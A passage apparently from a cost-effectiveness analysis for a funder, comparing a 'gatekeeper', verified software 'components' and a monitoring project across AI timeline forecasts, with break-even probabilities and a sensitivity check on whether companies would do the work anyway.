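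The case for the gatekeeper depends most on the timeline forecast. The gatekeeper is the best choice if the chance of short timelines is below about 59%. The components are best between 59% and 75%, and monitoring is best above 75%. The 40% premium in the last row is within the range of Forethought's two estimates, and it would raise the 59% limit to 67%.

The components' score would fall only from 10% to 8% even if the funder went from being certain of long timelines to being certain of short ones. A 50% chance that companies would do the same work anyway halves the score, and the components then score lower than one of the other projects whatever the forecast. Before paying for verified software, this funder would learn more from asking AI companies what they plan to verify, and water companies what they would install, than from another study of timelines.
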